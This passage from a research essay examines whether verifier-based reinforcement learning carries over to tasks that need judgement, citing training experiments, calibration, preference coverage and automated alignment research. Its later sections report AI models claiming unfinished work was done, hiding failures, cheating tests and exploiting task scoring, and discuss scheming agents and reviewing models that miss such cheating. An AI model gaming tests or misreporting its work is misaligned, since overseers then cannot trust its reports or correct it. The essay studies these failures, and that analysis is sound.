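It may not need to at first. If the judge can rank the current outputs, training moves the policy slightly towards the better ones, and the judge then ranks the new outputs. Many such steps could take the policy well past where it started, as long as the judge keeps ranking correctly. In these experiments the policy kept improving beyond 1,000 steps, while the standard rubric method levelled off within a few hundred. The gain also grew with model size, from a 54.6% win rate over the starting model at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

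Even so, the trained 4-billion-parameter model won only 40.0% of its contests with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 27.9% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Before training it had won 12.1% and 1.8%, so training closed much of the gap. But these results cover only stories that larger models could already surpass and that people could easily compare.

### Training without a stronger judge

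Rubrics and model judges provide a usable reward for some human-level tasks that require judgement. Annotators preferred the trained model's stories, and answers to medical questions improved on criteria that doctors had written. In both cases, people or better models could check the training judge's work. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agrees with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, which is enough to catch GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

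A frontier model in training has no such panel, because it may be better than every available judge. Developers could still use the signal that Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the policy's own probabilities, but Mahmoud and colleagues validated it against a stronger panel, and it can't detect a missing criterion because it uses the same rubric as training. Developers could also still attack the rubric and randomly omit criteria, but the attacks depend on a judge that recognises the defects, and random omission only slowed the decline.

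None of these studies trained a policy whose outputs were beyond what its evaluators could produce or reliably judge. Developers could come closer in formal mathematics by training a policy on hard theorems with a weak model judge that reads only written proofs, while Lean checks formal versions that the judge never sees. They would then know when the judge's scores stopped tracking correctness, even on proofs that no person had found. They still wouldn't know how a judge behaves where correctness is only part of what people want, as in advice on a pension reform.

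## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement-laden ones

Developers may not need to score judgement-laden tasks if training on other tasks also improves performance on them. A student who learns to check every line of a proof may also get better at finding the weak step in a legal argument. Similarly, according to the last part of premise 3, a model trained only against verifiers also becomes better at tasks that no verifier scores.

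The guarantees discussed so far cover only the kinds of prompt that training includes, so they neither support nor rule out the claim that training on checkable tasks improves performance on judgement-laden ones. Only experiments can show whether it does, and by how much.

One way to measure transfer is to compare it with what training on the judged tasks themselves would achieve. Let $J$ be average quality on judgement-laden prompts, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ver}}$ the same model after training against a verifier, and $\pi_{\text{pref}}$ the same model after training on judged prompts with a preference-based reward. The share of the gain that transfers is then

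$$T \;=\; \frac{J(\pi_{\text{ver}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{pref}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

A $T$ of 0 means no transfer, and a negative $T$ means verifier training did harm. Premise 3 requires a $T$ close to or above 1, because otherwise preference data still provide something that checkable tasks don't.

### Ability and conduct

Training on checkable tasks can improve a model's ability to do judgement-laden ones without improving its conduct, meaning what it does with that ability when nobody checks. For example, a model reviewing a pension forecast may be able to spot that the forecast assumes nobody retires early, but still call the forecast sound in its review. Asking the model about early retirement can show whether ability or conduct was the problem. If it names the flaw immediately, more practice at finding flaws would not have improved the review.

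In mathematics with a sound verifier, the most reliable way to pass is to be right, so training improves ability and conduct together. But the habit of solving the problem and the habit of producing whatever gets accepted receive the same reward. These habits produce different answers on tasks where a weak answer can look as good as a strong one, and verifier training alone doesn't determine which habit the model carries over to those tasks.

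### Same training, different prompts and rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of transferred ability in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model many times, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from several mostly scientific subjects, or everyday requests such as help with planning a school science project. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given a reference answer.

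They tested mathematics on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For open-ended requests they used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. Both benchmarks use win rates as scores, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for response length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
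| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half everyday requests | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Everyday requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

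Training on checkable tasks clearly improves performance on some judgement-laden ones. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, although no training prompt resembled the test. But the model trained on everyday requests reached 61.2 and was just as good at MATH500. The mathematics-trained model therefore achieved a fraction $T$ of 0.45 of the other model's gain on AlpacaEval, and 0.71 on Arena-Hard. These values differ partly because win rates are an arbitrary scale for quality, so neither should be taken as the true fraction.

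Gains from transfer also levelled off early. The mathematics model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through its prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. The model trained on everyday requests scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points. More checkable questions don't seem to help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3.

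The kind of prompt mattered more than the source of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, while keeping the reward model and moving from mathematics to everyday requests added 26.9. Preference data were still necessary, because no verifier could score the most useful prompts, and developers could train on them only with a reward that came from preferences. A defender of premise 3 who overlooks this might conclude that only variety matters and that preference data are incidental.

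In the other direction, training on everyday requests raised the MATH500 score nearly as much as training on mathematics did, though only 4.4% of the requests were about mathematics. The gains on one coding test were also about equal. A thousand everyday requests were enough for most of the mathematical gain. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, since almost any sensible reward might achieve that. Mathematics training still did better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

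Yin and colleagues also trained models in two stages. A model trained on mathematics and then on everyday requests scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than one trained only on everyday requests (80.3 against 79.4), but 12 points lower on AlpacaEval. If mathematics supplied most of what open-ended tasks need, the two-stage model should have finished ahead. In the opposite order, a final stage of mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

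### What the starting model still had to learn

Part of the transfer may come from the model learning to answer the request and then stop, which has little to do with reasoning. The starting model had learned only to predict text, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they reached the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3.2% did. This change would improve the score on almost any test, and a model can learn it from a verifier as well as from a reward model.

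The experiments with other starting models fit this explanation. The $T$ values below come from applying the formula to the published scores.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: start, mathematics with verifier, everyday requests with reward model | $T$ | $T$ on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3, 29.9, 61.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2, 35.6, 63.6 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8, 23.3, 35.1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

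The Llama model could already respond to instructions, and verifier training barely raised its open-ended scores, while training with the reward model still raised them considerably. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model also gained little in mathematics (43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500), so there was less improvement to carry over. Even so, the result makes the large gains in the first two rows a poor guide to gains in models that people already use as assistants.

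All of these models are small, each run took only a few hours, and the responses involved no long reasoning. Language models also judged all the open-ended responses, and a judge may favour the same kinds of response as the reward model. When a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated three of the models, the reward-trained model's lead over the mathematics model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, but the models' order stayed the same. The size of the mathematics model's shortfall therefore depends heavily on which model judges, but it is reasonably certain that there is one.

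### Other comparisons of mathematics and conversation

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports similar numbers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The starting model scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval. A version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 35.4, and one trained with a reward model on real users' requests scored 54.0. The training recipes differed in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Scores also varied widely among the mathematics-trained models, with one from DeepSeek scoring 16.2 and OpenThinker2-7B scoring 47.7.

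The gap was smaller in creative writing. On one writing benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics did about as well as the model trained from the same kind of untuned base with a preference-based reward (53.2 versus 54.0), although a model judge gave both scores. A version of the second model that also learned from another model's examples before reinforcement learning scored 65.7.

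A training technique can also transfer when the trained skill doesn't. Models trained on mathematics learn to reason at length before they answer, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether this also helps with open-ended requests. They used the same reward model to train pairs of models, one that reasoned first and one that answered directly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions, reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score from 45.6 to 58.7. In a separate comparison between two Llama models, human evaluators also preferred the one that reasoned. But the technique needed a good reward model. Scores fell on all three conversation benchmarks with a weaker one, so the limits of preference data still apply.

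Some of the harm people attribute to mathematics training comes from the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and the other learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

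| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising made-up claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning preserved or improved the other skills, while imitation damaged them badly. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency among more than 20 openly available models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation did. These results are encouraging for premise 3, but every test in the table has answers that a program can score. The results therefore show transfer between checkable tasks, but not how the training affects essays or advice.

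Transfer can fail even among checkable tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on other subjects tended to interfere with mathematics and science, while logic and puzzles were less affected.

### Confidence and attention to instructions

Training with a verifier may also damage qualities that the verifier doesn't measure, such as *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. People rely on calibration most when they can't check an answer themselves.

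A pass-or-fail reward does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.6 whether it claims to be certain or admits doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration on mathematics benchmarks and found that every starting model was overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. RLVR made the overconfidence worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that calibration also worsens on subjects outside the training data.

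Developers can repair this particular fault because a program can check it. Let $v$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model states. A standard penalty changes the reward to

$$v - (q - v)^2$$

A model that is right 60% of the time now earns 0.20 on average if it always claims certainty and 0.36, the maximum, if it states 60%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that adding a calibration reward to training improved calibration on new subjects as well. So better conduct can transfer too, at least when the reward includes it and the new questions have known answers. Nobody can compute $v$ for a judgement about which research programme deserves money, so developers would have to hope that calibration learned on answerable questions extends to such judgements.

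Training for reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) gave models mathematics problems with extra constraints from the user, and found that this training often made them worse at respecting the constraints, whether it used imitation or reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues, by contrast, saw a slight improvement after reinforcement learning. Both results can be right, because a model may still follow a formatting request in an ordinary conversation but lose track of it during a long calculation.

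### Gains across thousands of workplace tasks

The experiments above use small models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides evidence about frontier models. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to outputs from 41 models on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. Each task had to involve text, and using a language model had to save at least 10% of the time it took. On the nine-point rating scale, 7 meant that a manager could use the output without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

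Across all models, 60% of outputs scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable outputs rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, across types of work. In the preliminary version from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 ratings of some 3,000 tasks and also concluded that the improvement was broad.

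This is evidence against a strong form of Wei's verifier's law. If progress depended mainly on how easily a program can check a task, the newer models' gains would have clustered in software and mathematics, and they did not. Computer and mathematical work also had a lower success rate, with 55.6% of outputs usable, compared with 61.5% for community and social service and 61.0% for education. The computing tasks took longer on average, though, so the lower success rate may reflect their difficulty.

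Broad gains don't show that training on checkable tasks caused them. Between 2024 and 2025, developers expanded reinforcement learning against verifiers, but they also changed the training text, model size and preference data. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with a reward model on everyday requests improved conversation, mathematics and code together, without a verifier. Frontier models improved this way would produce much the same pattern of ratings. Identifying the cause would require rating the same model before and after a stage of verifier training, with everything else unchanged.

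The ratings also measure how good an output looks to an experienced worker. Each task included all the necessary information, models had to answer in at most 700 words, and nobody checked whether a plan worked or advice helped. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs may be an imperfect proxy for performance. Preference training optimises for much the same judgement, so the survey could overstate progress wherever a flaw is hard to see. Its highest score is "better than an average worker", which is far short of what a beyond-human task requires.

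### Overselling on work that is hard to check

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the apparent quality of AI outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially where checking is hard. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large or unusual tasks they often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or cheated without making that clear. He saw this less on standard programming and on work that a program can easily check.

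One of Greenblatt's examples shows that a model can leave a failure out of its report even when it is able to recognise it. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another and could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The model's summary said it had kept the old code for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said that it had not.

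The evidence is mostly Greenblatt's own experience and the impressions of people he had talked to. He points out that he uses models in unusual ways, often leaving groups of agents to work for a long time on very difficult problems, which probably makes such behaviour more common. He had heard that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, oversells less. He also can't always tell misleading conduct from incompetence, and he had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies. His account is good evidence that the pattern occurs in demanding use, but it can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

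Greenblatt attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices obvious failures but misses omissions, training rewards a model for skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. On this account, the behaviour comes from training directly on judged tasks with poor graders, not from verifier training transferring badly. But habits learned from flawed checks might also spread. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking learned in production training generalised into broader misalignment.

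Anthropic's models have had both kinds of training, so observing the finished models can't separate these explanations. Someone could test them by training one copy of a model only against sound verifiers and another on graded open-ended tasks as well, then comparing how honestly each reports unfinished work. Neither explanation supports premise 3. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are very capable at checkable programming, but they did not behave reliably on Greenblatt's harder tasks.

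Greenblatt found it useful to have a second copy of the model review the work. But reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated tended to look better even though they achieved less. When he tailored the reviews and instructions to the problem, they resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of a related one.

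Replies and later models provide only partial evidence. A reader of the Redwood Research post added examples from AI Village, a public project, where agents marked hacking challenges as complete without solving them and used a chess engine in a tournament between agents. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt, who had not used the model, guessed from the published documents that the improvement was modest for work like his. He noted that the model still exploited the scoring of impossible tasks about 20% of the time when told not to, much like earlier models. METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating attempts, which suggests that OpenAI's models had a related problem, though on tasks with automatic scoring.

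Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix much of this. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to getting useful work from models on tasks like his. He gave about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is little easier than producing it.

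## Whether judgement-laden tasks stay bound by preference coverage

Training on checkable tasks improves judgement-laden ones, but in the closest comparisons training on judged prompts improved them more. Developers who want the best advice or research plans therefore still need a reward for those tasks. The argument that preference coverage limits this reward has four steps:

1. No verifier exists for a judgement-laden task, so the reward has to come from judgements.
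2. People can judge only outputs that already exist.
3. The guarantee for learning from judgements covers only policies whose outputs resemble the judged ones.
4. A beyond-human output is better than any that people have produced, so it isn't among the judged ones and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Fresh comparisons

The set of judged outputs doesn't have to stay fixed. Developers can sample from the current policy, ask people to compare the samples, refit the reward model and repeat.

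Researchers also use "online" for something weaker. In the analysis by Song and colleagues, the model writes new answers during training, but a fixed reward model scores them without new human judgements. Even this weaker form reduces the coverage that training needs. Methods that train only on stored pairs, such as DPO, need data that cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs data that cover only the policies within a KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ from the starting policy, where $R'$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

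The difference comes from the penalty, which averages over the current policy's own outputs. A method that never samples from the policy can't compute this average, so it can't detect when probability has moved to answers outside the data. Song and colleagues added fresh samples to DPO only to compute the penalty. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL distance from the starting model fell from 69 to 49. The samples kept the policy closer to the data but gave no information about the quality of answers further away.

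Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse training with fresh judgements. In each round, the current policy writes one answer, the starting model writes another, and a judge picks the better one. The learner refits its model of the judge's preferences to all the comparisons so far and moves to the best policy under the new fit. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall is at most of order

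$$e^{\eta}\, d \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

Here $\eta$ is $1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\eta$. $N$ is the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be correct, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $d$ measures how many comparisons can differ substantially from all the earlier ones. The bound contains no ratio between the target policy and a fixed data source. If $d$ stays the same, going from 1,000 rounds to a million at most doubles the total shortfall, so the average per round falls at least 500-fold.

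The shortfall is measured only against the best policy under the KL penalty, and Wu and colleagues prove that this policy gives no answer more than $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the starting model does. With $\eta = 2$ the factor is 7.4, so an answer that the starting model gives once in a million outputs would appear at most 7.4 times in a million. Raising $\eta$ to 10 makes the factor about 22,000, so the same answer could make up to about 2% of outputs, but it also makes the bound on the shortfall thousands of times larger. Even with fresh comparisons, which remove the dependence on old data, the result still depends on what the starting model can already produce.

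In the example with answers P, Q and R, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that judges would prefer R to Q 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would be enough to show that preference. But if the model writes R once in 1,000 outputs, human judges have to read about 1,000 outputs to find it. They would need days of work to do this for a single prompt, while a verifier would need only a little computation.

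Preference training requires many judgements, even when each one is easy. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on more than 1.4 million human comparisons, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). At a minute each, these would take about 23,000 hours. Comparing two research plans properly might take an expert an hour. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers, 1.4 million such comparisons would cost $210 million and take 700 years of full-time work. A narrower purpose would need far fewer comparisons, and a model judge could do most of the reading, but then the judge's own mistakes would matter again.

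So step 2 fails for tasks such as story writing, where the model sometimes produces a better output and people can recognise it quickly. It still applies where good outputs are rare or an expert needs an afternoon to judge each one.

### Coverage of qualities instead of whole outputs

The plain coverage ratio treats every output as unrelated to every other. A memo that combines two qualities counts as uncovered if nobody has judged that combination, even when judges have seen each quality many times. Suppose instead that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(y) = \theta^\top \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ lists how much of each quality an answer has and $\theta$ lists what each quality is worth. The learner then has to estimate only the weights, and the coverage coefficient that Song and colleagues use for this case is

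$$C_{\text{feat}}(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \phi(y)\big], \qquad \Sigma \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\phi(y)\,\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how often each quality appears in the data and which qualities appear together. The coefficient is small when the target's qualities are common in the data, and infinite when the target has a quality that never varies in the data.

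Suppose judges compare memos on the pension age with one plain memo that has none of the listed qualities. The difference in features in each comparison is then just the other memo's features. Half of the memos compared with the plain one have sound forecasts and muddled prose, and the other half have clear prose and poor forecasts. $\Sigma$ then has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each quality adds 2 to the coefficient.

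| Target policy always writes | Ratio over whole outputs | Coefficient over features |
|---|---|---|
| A memo with sound forecasts only | 2 | 2 |
| A memo with clear prose only | 2 | 2 |
| A memo with both | Infinite | 4 |
| A memo with both and a new way to share the cost between generations | Infinite | Infinite |

The comparisons determine the score of a memo with both qualities, even though nobody has judged one, and its coefficient is only twice that of the familiar memos. They give no estimate for the new way to share the cost. If one in 100 compared memos had that quality alone, the quality would add 100 to the coefficient, which would then be large but finite. A few thousand comparisons aimed at a new quality can therefore do more for coverage than a million of the old kind.

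A feature can even change the pessimistic learner's choice from Q to R. If P, Q and R differ only in how much they have of a single quality, with amounts of 0, 1 and 3, then the fitted gap of 1.00 between P and Q implies a score of 3.00 for R. The lower bound for R becomes three times 0.86, or 2.58, so the learner now picks R.

This argument assumes that a memo's value is the sum of the values of its soundness and its clarity. But clear prose might make a memo with sound forecasts more useful and a memo with wrong ones more harmful, because more people would act on it. The developers could allow for this by adding "sound and clear together" as a third feature, but no memo in the comparisons has that feature, so the coefficient for the memo with both qualities becomes infinite again.

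Song and colleagues tested extrapolation in a simulation with 100 answers, each described by 16 features. Simulated judges compared only the first 50, and the best answer was among the others. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the best answer more likely and the answers the judges had preferred less likely. In a second simulation with 500 answers and no shared features, DPO shifted probability to unseen answers that could be arbitrarily bad.

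The simulated learner received the right list of features. A reward model for language has to learn its own features, and nobody can compute the coefficient without knowing which features matter to the true reward. Some beyond-human work probably combines familiar qualities in a new way, such as a report that draws on more specialisms than any one person has mastered. Step 3 is too strict for such work. But for a theory of inflation that rests on a new idea, developers cannot tell beforehand whether the reward model already has the features it needs.

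### Rewards from late outcomes

For some tasks, no program can check the model's answer when it is written, but later events can supply a reward. For example, a program can score a forecast by whether it came true, or software by whether it crashed in use. This scoring doesn't require anyone's preferences, so step 1 is false for these tasks.

Developers don't always have to wait for answers, because they can use questions whose answers became known after the model's training cutoff. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing AI systems in a similar way, on completed research projects they could not have read about.

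An outcome helps more when it can be used to score more outputs. We can score a thousand different forecasts against one published inflation figure, including forecasts unlike any that people have made. With a pension reform, we only see the outcome of the version that parliament passed. If a model writes eight proposals for the same reform, at least seven never get a reward, and the records of past reforms are a fixed dataset with its own coverage ratio.

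| Task | What eventually supplies the reward | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting next month's inflation | The published figure | One figure a month |
| Redesigning a shop's web page | Sales and error reports | Only versions that go live get a reward |
| Choosing which applicant to hire | The work of the person hired | It takes a year or more, and rejected applicants never supply an outcome |
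| Raising the pension age | Employment and poverty over decades | It comes too late to guide training |
| Sharing costs fairly between generations | Nothing | Facts alone don't settle what is fair |
| Deciding whether an AI system is safe to release | The system's conduct after release | A mistake may do serious harm before anyone can learn from it |

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* addresses the last row. The note, which a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for colleagues, suggests that AI systems may take over safety work more slowly than capabilities work, because safety research may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe.

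Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 70%. Under the squared-error score, the first forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, and it takes nearly 400 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Short-term forecasting can supply that many questions, but changes of government and new pension systems are too rare to do so.

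Some apparent outcomes are really users' judgements. Developers can count complaints or check whether users come back, but a flattering adviser may get fewer complaints and keep more users than an honest one.

### What a missing guarantee implies

Even where all four steps hold, they don't imply that training will fail. Zhan and colleagues prove that there are problems on which every learner fails, but their proof doesn't identify which real tasks are among them. The theory also counts only the comparisons as evidence, but a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of good and bad writing. Song and colleagues found that their modified DPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning with a reward model, and they suggest that learned reward functions may generalise better than their theory accounts for.

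Results so far are mixed. Policies learned to exploit DeepSeek's reward model and GPT-4o-mini's grades, but false progress showed no upward trend when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. A learned score can therefore stay useful well beyond the outputs that shaped it, but developers can't assume this without testing.

For many tasks, developers can test whether training worked without a theoretical guarantee. For example, annotators tested it by comparing 500 pairs of stories each. On these tasks, poor coverage limits what developers can know before training, but the results may still be good. Without a reliable judge, developers can't find out how good the results are even after training.

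### Judges who cannot tell better from worse

More comparisons can cure poor coverage, but not *judge error*, in which people have seen the relevant outputs and judged them wrongly.

Suppose judges now see R as often as Q, so coverage is no longer a problem. R is better by two points, but it is unfamiliar, and the judges pick Q in 70% of comparisons. R's fitted score minus Q's is then $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85. A million comparisons would determine this figure to within 0.005, and it would still have the wrong sign.

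Adding judges can make the result more stable without making it right. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of picking the better output, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right about 2% of the time. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell the two panels apart, because their majorities are equally large on average.

Pessimism doesn't protect against this kind of error either. With so many comparisons, the lower bound for Q would be just below its fitted score, so a pessimistic learner would still choose Q.

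Debate and assisted judging are meant to reduce judge error. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, so a person may have to settle only one decisive point. Other methods split a hard question into smaller ones, or have AI systems help the judge evaluate an answer. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles on difficult research questions. Some of the smaller questions may still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may share the same mistake. Splitting is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but whether they do in this kind of research is an open question.

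### Automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. AI developers hope that AI agents will do more and more of it, eventually including making their own successors safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

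Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, though people can judge it easily. The paper calls a fuzzy task *hard-to-supervise* if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people can judge well, so they don't accept good writing by current models as evidence that the same training will work on hard-to-supervise tasks.

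Their main example is estimating the probability that a new AI agent isn't *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Researchers can't put the agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the agent.

Someone also has to combine the results. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption about how models behave, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, which would leave the probability at about 33%. Treating the papers as independent could therefore understate the probability by a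 factor of more than 300, even if each paper is sound.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect, such as naming a test file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model that takes it.
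- Copies of one model share its blind spots, so they are poor checks on one another.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

They also cite the developers' own measurements on easier work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

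Most of this is judge error, so new comparisons wouldn't fix it. In many sciences, later evidence corrects such errors. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but physics abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such correction, because a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

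### Ten alignment failures with a score

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is the most substantial evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment research. It covers ten known failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, invented claims and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

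For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} \;=\; \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks that tested for the same failure. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

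For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so several different tests of deception evidently specify honesty better than one.

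Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was inflated because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison shows the value of cheap, repeated trials (an agent cost about $4 an hour) more than better judgement.

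In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is striking for so little data, but the audit covered only the ten failures.

None of this answers Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because success is measurable, and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version has a narrower title and credits "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The change is sensible because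 language models grade some of the benchmarks and all of the audits.

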